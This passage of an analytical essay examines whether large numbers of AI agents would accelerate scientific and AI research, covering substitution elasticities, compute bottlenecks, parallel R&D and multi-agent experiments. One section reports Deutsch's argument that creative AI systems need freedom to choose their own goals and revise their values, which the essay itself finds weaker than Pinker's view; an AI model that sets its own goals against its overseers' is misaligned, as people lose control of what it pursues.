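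Deutsch rejects the first half of that answer. He argues that a fundamental discovery creates new easy problems as well as using up old ones, citing his own field as an example. Nobody could have worked on quantum computers before both quantum theory and the theory of computation existed. Both were well developed within a few decades, and many able people worked on each, but the idea of combining them came only in the 1980s. Deutsch blames bad philosophy in physics and computer scientists' habit of treating computation as pure mathematics. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that without such obstacles physicists might have invented quantum computers in the 1930s. He adds that funding, careers and education now discourage fundamental work even more than they did then.

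If this is true, additional researchers would mostly do more of the same, since they would face the same grant committees and career rules. Quantum computing does show that a field full of clever people can neglect an opportunity for decades. But it is one case, told by someone with strong views on what his colleagues should have been doing. Academic culture also can't easily explain why research productivity has fallen so far in chips and corn, where companies do much of the research and have a strong incentive to fund whatever works. Pinker's answer, that both causes contribute, fits the evidence better.

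### What changes with AI agents

Most of the losses in the lost-talent studies come from people who never take up research. These losses do not apply to AI agents, because a company can assign a million copies of a program to chemistry immediately. That assignment does not depend on family wealth, having inventors as neighbours, or whether finance pays better.

However, the owners of the computers then make the choice, and Baumol's argument applies to them as much as to workers. An owner who wants profit will put the agents to work on advertising, lawsuits or high-speed share trading if those earn more than basic science. Owners are especially likely to neglect discovery where others can freely use the result. Governments and charities could pay for such research, as they do now with human scientists, but a cheap supply of capable agents would not by itself lead anyone to use them for it.

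Agents that do work on research still need good problems, and Deutsch and Pinker disagree about whether someone else can supply them. Pinker thinks a machine can be given a task, such as finding a new cure, without any wish for freedom. Deutsch replies that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a solution will need. In 1900 nobody who wanted abundant electricity would have suggested studying the uranium atom, and a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepts that a machine should be free to use any knowledge, but asks why it should also be free to choose its goals. Deutsch answers that a creative system has to choose between approaches such as steam, chemistry and sunlight, and must be able to change the values it uses to choose.

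The uranium example is a good reason not to restrict what agents may read or consider. It is a weaker reason to let them set their own goals, because a system can change its approach many times while pursuing the goal it was given. AI systems have since found new results on problems that people chose for them, which also supports Pinker's view. Deutsch's point is stronger for discoveries like quantum computing, where the hard part was noticing that there was a problem. How well AI agents judge what is worth investigating is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

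Researchers also have to be free to disagree. As Deutsch told Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), every student who wants to contribute to a science hopes to find something that every scientist in the field is wrong about. An agent trained to please its users or defer to experts may be poor at this. Copies of a single system also probably share many mistaken assumptions, so if one copy overlooks an error, a thousand others may too. Human researchers who differ in training and background are less likely to make the same mistake, which gives some support to the claim on the IYBSSD 2022 website that people in different environments will open up new fields of knowledge.

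Criticism takes work as well as freedom. Harris, a writer and podcaster, says in the same conversation that nobody has time to check everyone else's work, so people have to trust the scientific community to catch errors and fraud. That trust becomes harder to justify if a million agents produce more results than anyone can check. Agents can do some of the checking, and in mathematics a program can verify a formal proof with very little room for error. In most other subjects, a good critic has to think of what might have gone wrong.

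The table lists the conditions under which ability leads to discovery, with the evidence for each. AI agents most easily meet the conditions with the best evidence. A large supply of agents would do least to satisfy the last two conditions, whose effects nobody has measured well.

| Condition | Evidence from human research | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Able people actually take up research | Strong: people with equal test scores have very different careers depending on family and country | Easily met, because the owner can assign any number of copies |
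| Newcomers learn early what a field does | Fairly strong: children tend to invent in the same fields as the inventors around them | Training supplies much of this |
| Discovery pays as well as other uses of talent | Moderate: historical cases and a comparison of countries | Depends on what earns the owner most, or on public funding |
| Someone looks for new problems and can drop old ones | Weak: single cases, such as the late start of quantum computing | Depends on the agents' judgement and on how much freedom their instructions allow |
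| Critics can challenge accepted ideas and have time to check new ones | Weak: mainly Deutsch's argument and the example of Athens | Has to come from human critics, formal checks or agents that don't share the same errors |

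## When experiments, equipment or computing power are the limit

A researcher with a good problem and the freedom to pursue it may still have to wait for an experiment. Biologists need mice, astronomers need telescope time, and people who improve AI models need computing power to train test versions. If the number of astronomers rises tenfold and the number of telescopes stays the same, most of the new astronomers will have to analyse existing data. Their work could add a great deal of knowledge or almost none, depending on how well analysis can replace new observations.

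### Labour without experiments

Economists describe this with a production function that has two inputs, here labour (L) and experiments (E):

S = [½·L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

S is research effort, which here includes experiments as well as labour, and the two coefficients of one half give these inputs equal weight. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will use about σ percent more labour per experiment.

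When σ is 0, the scarcer input alone determines output. When σ is between 0 and 1, more labour can partly make up for missing experiments, but output has a ceiling. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L·E) and the ceiling disappears.

Suppose L and E both start at 1, so S is 1, and a laboratory then adds labour while E stays at 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to S = 2L/(L + 1), so ten times the labour raises S to 20/11, or about 1.82.

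| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

σ is very hard to estimate from small changes in labour. Doubling the labour raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 41 percent if it is 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in a real laboratory's records. With a hundred times the labour, output is five times as high if σ is 1 as it is if σ is 0.5.

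The ceiling also rises with E. A laboratory that has ten times the labour and a σ of 0.5 gains only 0.09 percent from one percent more labour, but 0.91 percent from one percent more experiments. (Duplicated work, which lowers λ, is a separate loss.)

### A budget spread over many tasks

Most projects need far more than two inputs. To design a cancer drug, researchers have to find a harmful mutation, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats research as a set of such tasks. In Jones's framework, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of tasks it can perform, how productive it is at them per dollar, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress (σ).

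The laboratory in this model has a fixed budget, which it can move between tasks. In the extreme case where AI does some tasks perfectly and for nothing, the rate of progress at first rises by a factor of

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

where f is the share of the budget that used to go to those tasks. Take f as one third and σ as 0.5. Free work on a third of the project raises progress by half. The laboratory can then spend the money it has saved on the other tasks, which raises progress by half again, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25.

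Roughly a third of US research spending does not go to labour. The table uses this share as its starting point and adds human tasks that AI might take over.

| What AI does perfectly and for nothing | f | Ceiling if σ is 0.5 | Ceiling if σ is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1/6 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 1/3 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Those and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
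| Those and half of human tasks | 2/3 | 9 | 27 |
| Those and 90 percent of human tasks | 14/15 | 225 | 3,375 |

Unlimited intelligence helps less than one might expect when it is applied to only a few tasks, and the last few tasks that AI takes over make an enormous difference. Non-labour tasks are also a limit, because they include the work of microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which would still cost money however intelligent AI became.

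Machine-learning research is one field for which the paper offers a measured share. In PaperBench, a test from 2025, AI systems tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, which the test's designers had divided into 8,316 tasks. The best system managed 21 percent. If all tasks cost the same and AI did that 21 percent for nothing, the formula with a σ of 0.5 gives 0.79^(−2), so researchers could reproduce papers at most 1.6 times as fast. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. At 80 percent of tasks the ceiling would be 25, and at 90 percent it would be 100. (This treats the computing power for the experiments as free, which it certainly isn't.)

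A small acceleration can still matter if it lasts. Benjamin Jones points out that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, about the 44 percent increase in the table's first row, living standards after 150 years would be some 50 times their starting level instead of about 15 times. With a positive β, however, the boost would fade unless research effort kept growing.

### Where the values of σ come from

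In earlier work, Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their results imply that σ is below 1 in all of them and about 0.5 in the typical field. But they used differences among the people in a team, not in equipment, so their estimates measure how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. That may be quite different from how far a good idea can make up for a missing experiment.

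There is also some looser historical evidence. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones says that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while productivity in the economy has roughly tripled. Statistical software can do in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have advanced ten times as fast since the software arrived. This is good evidence that making one task free is not enough to speed up overall progress by a similar factor. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that could take over most of the tasks, including the choice of what to calculate.

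Forecasters of AI progress have mostly taken σ from estimates for other parts of the economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that current models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on general estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Within that range, extra labour on its own could do anything from adding nothing to multiplying output about thirtyfold.

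### Four AI laboratories and two answers

The choices AI companies make ought to be better evidence than data on factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one company in one year.

Computing power became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' pay. If computing and labour can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee, and they did. The size of this response gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would mean that enough researchers could make up for any shortage of computing power.

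However, as models grow, researchers may need larger tests, and so more computing power, to find out whether an idea works on them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also ran a version in which E is the number of experiments close in size to the company's main training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of a test near their size rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

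The same 27 observations thus support both conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The version based on raw computing power has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the adjustment changed it completely.

A more serious problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this makes the number of experiments constant, even though σ should be estimated from changes in that number.

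Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. By this estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much. The two estimates may define research differently, and an incorrect ratio would do no harm if it were constant. But when estimates for one company in one year differ this much, there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

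The labour data have problems too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some pay figures come from job advertisements. The companies were also expanding everything at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even at a σ of 1, a fixed amount of computing power can limit progress severely if it has a large weight in research. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing and one third on researchers. With those weights, ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.15, compared with 3.16 if the weights were equal.

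Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would remove most of the guesswork. However, only a few companies could afford to run this experiment at the scale of the largest models, where the two versions differ.

### Better software makes experiments cheaper

All of these calculations hold E fixed while labour grows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that E and labour would grow together in AI research. Researchers value computing power for the experiments it lets them run. If they find a way to train a model of the same ability with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. They can also run more AI researchers, or better ones.

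This is a strong reply, because doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is. A low σ limits progress only when one input falls behind the other.

The two inputs can grow at different rates. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. Suppose that, with the chips fixed, the number of experiments they can run grows in proportion to A^u and the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A^v. The table shows how research effort changes when σ is 0.5 and A rises a hundredfold, with both inputs starting at 1.

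| Effect of better software | Effective labour | Experiments | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments get no cheaper (u = 0, v = 1) | 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Experiments benefit half as much (u = 0.5, v = 1) | 100 | 10 | 18.2 |
| Both benefit equally (u = 1, v = 1) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even in the middle case, reducing the computing power that experiments need raises the gain from twofold to eighteenfold. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits the rate of progress, and progress then accelerates only if λ times that input's exponent exceeds β. There is some reason to expect u to be smaller than v. Experiments consist largely of training models, while AI researchers are models that are already trained, so a technique that reduces the computing power needed for one may do little for the other.

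AI researchers and experiments also use the same chips. A company that runs more agents has less computing power left for testing their ideas, unless it buys more chips or makes its software more efficient. Tadepalli's model has a related limit. When AI takes over more research tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computing has to stretch across all of them. (Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing used for experiments, so the model can't show how the two uses compete.)

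### Do the experiments have to be large?

Forethought's reply fails if researchers need tests near the size of the largest models. Better software lets a company run more experiments on models of a given ability, but the company can still run at most a hundred experiments at once if each takes 1 percent of its computing power.

Forethought answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. It adds that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero. At that value the scarcer input determines output, so having fewer large experiments should have slowed progress no matter how many researchers the companies hired.

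That argument may have a flaw. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help larger models more. If so, the measured gains could have continued because companies built larger models, even as the rate of new discoveries fell. Such changes would also be hard to recognise in small tests. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise regards the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate.

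Forethought gives other reasons to expect a high σ in AI research. Most estimates for the wider economy come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. A better researcher can design a more informative experiment or stop a hopeless one early. There may also be several routes to better AI, and researchers can take whichever needs the least computing power. Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing power would start to matter only after AI labour had grown many times over.

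That range rests largely on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress at least tenfold and probably thirtyfold. The judgement is reasonable but comes close to assuming the answer. The argument that experiments come to need less computing power is stronger, because it holds for any value of σ.

### From proofs to clinical trials

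A shortage of experiments matters much more in some fields than in others. Pure mathematics needs hardly any experiments, since a mathematician can test an idea by trying to prove it. Much software is similar, because a programmer can run thousands of tests at very little cost. Benjamin Jones expects that a superintelligent system could multiply progress enormously in such fields, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

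In his 2026 talk he groups machine learning with the fields that need only a computer. This may obscure how much computing power the work needs. Testing a new training method doesn't require a laboratory, but it can use a great deal of scarce computing power. AI research therefore falls somewhere between mathematics and biology, and is probably nearer to mathematics because its own discoveries reduce the computing power its experiments need.

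Better drug-design software does not shorten the time mice take to grow or patients take to recover. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades and won its creators a Nobel prize. Suppose working out protein shapes used to account for 5 percent of the cost of developing a drug. If σ is 0.5, making that step free would speed up drug development by 11 percent.

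The studies of AI in the drug industry mostly concern early stages. In *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Innovation*, Lou and Wu used patents and job postings to measure drug companies' AI skills and found that AI mainly affects the earliest stage of discovery. In *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, Barbosu (2026) describes a newer system, Robin, as an important advance that could reshape early-stage work.

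Better early research can still reduce the number of later tests needed. Suppose a country's hospitals can run 100 drug trials a year, and one drug in ten works. AI agents that propose ten times as many equally promising drugs add nothing, because the hospitals can't run more trials. If the agents choose better, so that one drug in five works, the same trials produce 20 useful drugs instead of 10. Perfect choices would produce 100, so in this example better selection can substitute for at most a tenfold increase in trials.

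Better predictions can also worsen a shortage of tests. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models innovation as a search in several costly stages and finds that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. A company may discover that many candidates it would have ignored are worth testing, or it may drop candidates that it now expects to fail.

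Some of the delay comes from rules and organisation, which people can change without new science. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes Capable, a company founded on the idea that AI will speed up drug discovery. Capable moved quickly because it had its own animal facility, experimental protocols approved in advance, veterinarians on standby and a reorganised laboratory. Blekhman takes this as a reason to doubt that AI by itself will accelerate science. Capable's experience also fits the arithmetic of σ, because plentiful labour makes experiments more valuable. With ten times the labour and a σ of 0.5, doubling a laboratory's experiments raises its output from 1.82 to 3.33, while doubling its labour again raises output only to 1.90.

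## How far research can be divided among many workers at once

Even a laboratory with all the equipment it wants has to find useful work for each additional researcher. It could have them try different approaches to the same problem. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, part of the RAND Corporation's research for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) concluded that this is worthwhile when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when nobody can tell beforehand which approach is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

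### Several prototypes at once

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines in detail an example about a new fighter aircraft that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With a probability of 0.4, the design turns out to be good, and engineers can finish it for another $50 million in another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it needs only one of them to be good.

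| Prototypes built at once | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | 64 percent | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | 78 percent | $91 million | 46 months |
| 5 | 92 percent | $104 million | 42 months |
| 10 | 99 percent | $150 million | 40 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it often spares the Air Force from finishing a poor design. The third costs slightly more than it saves, but is worth building if the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month sooner. The gains from further prototypes shrink quickly. The aircraft takes at least 40 months with any number of prototypes, because engineers have to test a design before they can finish it.

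Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper strategy: building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good one. With at most three prototypes, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any option in the table, but takes almost 66 months. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to save time. The case for trying one approach after another is stronger if researchers learn from each failure, but weaker if parallel teams can borrow from one another as they go.

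When time matters enough, the extra cost of pursuing several methods at once can be worth paying. In 1942 the US government was backing five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. The centrifuge had looked like one of the two best methods in December 1941, but the government cancelled the centrifuge plant eleven months later. If the government had backed only that method, it would have had to start again with another.

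### Attempts that fail together

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, and fifty are almost certain to. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on one assumption, such as one about what causes a disease, which has an even chance of being right. Every attempt fails if the assumption is wrong, and each succeeds with probability 0.2 if it is right, so a single attempt still works one time in ten. The chance of at least one success among k attempts is then 0.5·(1 − 0.8^k), which never exceeds 50 percent.

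| Attempts | Chance of a success if attempts are independent | If they share an assumption with a 50 percent chance of being right | If that chance is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent | 34 percent | 19 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 45 percent | 20 percent |
| 50 | 99 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |

In the last column, fifty attempts are hardly more likely to produce a success than two independent ones, which would have a 19 percent chance. In the middle column, the correlation between any two attempts is only 0.11, which would be hard to detect in a handful of projects, but it halves the chance that a very large effort succeeds.

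Scherer warns that human organisations also get more duplicate results when they run many projects but favour certain broad approaches. The problem is probably worse with copies of a single AI model, whose biases Trammell describes as highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI models to become more diverse. Developers can change a neural network much more than anyone can change a human brain, so a team of AI agents could eventually be more varied than a human team of the same size.

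### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Most research consists of many steps, some of which can't begin until others have finished. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once.

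Computer scientists use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a job can go when many processors share it. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and k workers can split the rest evenly, they finish

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast as one worker. When s is 10 percent, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than 10 times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites the law as a hard upper bound on what parallel work can achieve.

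*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule to people who work with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that has to happen in sequence. It adds Brooks's law, under which the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size because any two members may need to talk. A third rule, Gustafson's law, is more encouraging because it allows extra workers to take on a larger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. Similarly, a huge research workforce could investigate many more questions at once, even if it couldn't answer any one of them much faster.

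In AI research, training a model is a long step that researchers can't easily divide. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If each generation of models needs a three-month run and has to wait for the generation before it, there can be at most four generations a year, however many researchers there are. Capability would then grow 16-fold a year if each generation were twice as capable as the last, which is an extremely fast but constant rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar path, in which growth accelerates while automation shortens the time between generations and then settles at a fast exponential rate.

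Chan and colleagues mention two possible ways around this limit. Researchers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient methods can reduce the training that a given level of capability requires. There is no direct evidence on how much either could help. Buying enough chips to try every possible model at once would not get around the limit. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every possible model would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

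Unlike people, AI agents can be made to think faster. Up to a point, a company can use the same chips to run 10,000 agents at ten times the speed instead of 100,000 agents at normal speed. The smaller group is easier to coordinate and finishes a long chain of reasoning sooner. But faster thinking does not shorten experiments. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for results, thinking ten times as fast makes the project only 1.8 times as fast.

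### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell calls the tools and methods that relax these limits parallelization technology. One example is the software Anthropic has developed for running teams of agents, which lets a single project make productive use of more computing power at once. Trammell argues that useful research effort is the lesser of two quantities: the effort available, and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. With P for the second quantity, one can write this rule into the standard formula as

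dA/dt = θ·[min(S, P)]^λ·A^(1−β)

Suppose λ is 0.75 and current tools can absorb the work of 10,000 researchers. Increasing the number of researchers from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the flow of new ideas by 5.6, as in the standard formula. Increasing it further to a million adds nothing until P increases, whereas the standard formula predicts another 32-fold gain.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has been the more important limit. If so, historical estimates of λ don't show where the ceiling is, and they could be badly wrong about a sudden surge in researchers. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that a little over a year of growth in effective computing power could make it possible to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost, and that this might raise research output by far more than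 the growing difficulty of research lowers it. If Trammell is right, the gain also depends on how much P rises over that period.

Extra researchers probably become less useful gradually, as in the earlier example of a field with 100 open problems, rather than all at once at a sharp ceiling. But the difference matters little when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, because most of them would also have little to add if λ kept falling towards zero.

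Switching from people to AI agents would raise the ceiling, because new agents don't need years of training and can easily exchange code and experimental records. Trammell expects a large one-time jump for this reason. After that, raising P further is a research problem with the same limits as any other.

The outcome depends on how quickly P rises as AI improves. Suppose AI agents do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, A, and suppose P grows in proportion to A^q. If q is below 1, P soon becomes the limit, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λq − β). The table uses λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, and starts from a growth rate that would make software 2.7 times as good in a year. Its rows correspond to Trammell's three cases.

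| How parallelization technology improves | Result | Years until software is 100 times as good | Years until it is a million times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort (q = 1 or more) | Growth accelerates as in the standard model | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| More slowly than research effort, but fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas (q = 0.8) | Growth accelerates more slowly | 3.7 | 7.5 |
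| Just fast enough to sustain exponential growth (q = 2/3) | Growth is steady | 4.6 | 13.8 |

At a still lower q, growth would slow down. Nobody has measured q, so the numbers only illustrate how strongly growth depends on it. The three cases are also hard to tell apart at first, because the times they take to reach a hundredfold improvement differ by less than two years.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially when people use it to predict dates. Chan and colleagues mention that researchers may struggle to divide the most valuable work, but the main evidence they cite on diminishing returns is an estimate of r, the return to research. Because r is a single constant ratio, estimating it cannot reveal a ceiling that past research never reached.

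### One agent, four agents or a team

Agents are cheap enough that researchers can run the same project several times with different numbers of them. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used four problems whose solutions a program can score. Two were grid puzzles, one about drawing rectangles and the other about reaching targets in few moves. The other two problems were to speed up a program for a simulated chip and to improve a script that trains a small language model for five minutes.

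They compared three arrangements of agents. A single agent spent the whole budget, four separate agents split the same budget without seeing one another's work, and a team of four split it but could read one another's solutions. The team restarted three times, each time keeping only its best solution. Each run cost $20, or $40 for the chip program, and all the agents used the same model. The table gives averages over three runs.

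| Problem | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle puzzle (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Movement puzzle (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Chip program (clock cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Language-model training (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents did better than one on three of the four problems. Much of the gain seems to come from reducing the risk of a bad result. On the rectangle puzzle, the best single-agent run scored 961, close to the best four-agent run's 1,007, but the single agents' scores varied nearly four times as much and their average was much lower. This pattern is expected when four agents make separate attempts and only the best one counts.

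The separate agents then stalled on some of the problems. In the second half of the budget, they improved by only 1.2 percent on the rectangle puzzle and 2.4 percent on the chip program, though they kept improving on the movement puzzle. The cause seems to be the growing record of each agent's past attempts. As this record grew, agents made smaller changes and reasoned less before each one. On the chip program, single agents spent two thirds of their money on turns that produced no new solution, almost always because the agent had concluded that no further progress was possible. One agent concluded this at 1,710 cycles but later got down to 1,644, still far from the best team's 1,077.

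Tan and colleagues tested the effect of restarting by giving each agent in a stalled team 30 more attempts at the rectangle puzzle. When the agents kept their memories, their best score rose by 1.4 percent. When they restarted without them from the best solution, it rose by 9.2 percent, at about 60 percent of the cost. The test covered one problem with three repetitions, and the gains from restarting varied widely, so the 9.2 percent is a rough figure. A stalled single agent also gained more by restarting (4.5 percent) than by continuing with its memory (1.6 percent). Some of the team's advantage in the table therefore comes from restarts, which an agent working alone could also use.

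These experiments test how best to divide a fixed budget, not how much more a larger budget would produce. They do offer some evidence on whether working in parallel reduces output. Four agents that each work as fast as a lone agent will spend the same budget in about a quarter of the time. If λ were below 1, the four should produce less, because effort spread over time would achieve more than the same effort applied at once. They produced at least as much, so parallel work did not reduce output at this very small scale, mainly because the lone agent got stuck.

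### Keeping agents from agreeing too soon

Agents that share their results can spread a good idea quickly, but they also become more alike. Before its first restart, the team in Tan and colleagues' experiment was 13 percent ahead of the separate agents on the movement puzzle and slightly behind on the rectangle puzzle. Tan and colleagues also cite experiments in which teams with short budgets often failed to beat one strong agent, and in which identical agents added less and less as their outputs became correlated.

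One remedy is to give agents different roles. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a leader agent assigns each researcher agent a direction and passes on findings along with the conditions under which they held. The leader can bring in at most one other agent to help with an unsolved problem, so that the whole team does not pursue the same doubtful diagnosis, but it can send a well-supported solution to any agent that might need it.

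Zhou and colleagues tested this on programs for graphics chips, in seven combinations of task and model. Agents that shared results and had roles wrote programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those of independent agents, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than those of agents that shared results but had no roles. These ranges imply that in at least one of the seven combinations, agents that shared results without roles wrote a program about 10 percent slower than that of the independent agents.

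Another remedy is to limit what agents can see. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents can all see the best solution so far, they tend to abandon their own approaches and refine that one. In its system, each agent sees only the line of work it is continuing, while a coordinating agent reads summaries of everything and decides which lines to extend. Virk and colleagues also had to stop the coordinator from suggesting specific ideas, because it could get stuck on a narrow set of them. The system beat one with a shared memory on 10 of 15 problems and matched it on 2. Each system ran only once on each problem, so luck may explain some of the differences.

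In a separate test, Virk and colleagues divided 60 attempts in five ways, from 5 agents making 12 attempts each to 30 agents making 2 each. They also let a coordinator decide during the search whether to start new lines of work or continue old ones. The coordinator did better than the best fixed division on four of five problems, which suggests that the most useful number of simultaneous agents changes during a project. But the coordinator used a stronger model than the agents, which may have helped even though it could only choose which solution to build on.

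In Trammell's terms, all of these methods raise P, and they need little more than rules about who sees what and when to start again. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use large numbers of agents, but a rule that keeps 30 agents diverse may not do the same for a million.

### Growing populations on one problem

Trammell proposes an experiment that would measure the ceiling more directly. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, and record how much progress each makes in a fixed time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. The results would show at what point extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how far better coordination tools move that point.

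Limits on parallel work are hard to distinguish from the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose a hundred agents achieve only ten times as much in a week as one agent does. They may have duplicated one another's work, or they may have used up the easy improvements. Comparing them with one agent that works for much longer would help to separate these explanations, because that agent would run out of easy improvements too. A hundred agents should get as far in one week as a single agent does in 100 weeks if λ is 1, but only as far as it does in about 32 weeks if λ is 0.75.

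The experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Virk and colleagues do part of this by holding total effort fixed and varying how many agents share it. They do not test what happens when total effort grows with the number of agents. Such a test would not be expensive for problems like the puzzles. A thousand agents that each spent $20, as a single agent did in Tan and colleagues' tests, would cost $20,000.

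Some companies already do a lot of automated work on Trammell's suggested problem. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks to improve the method of training NanoGPT. The agents reduced the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. The experiment compared the two agents and did not vary how many were working, so it does not show what a hundred times as many would have achieved.

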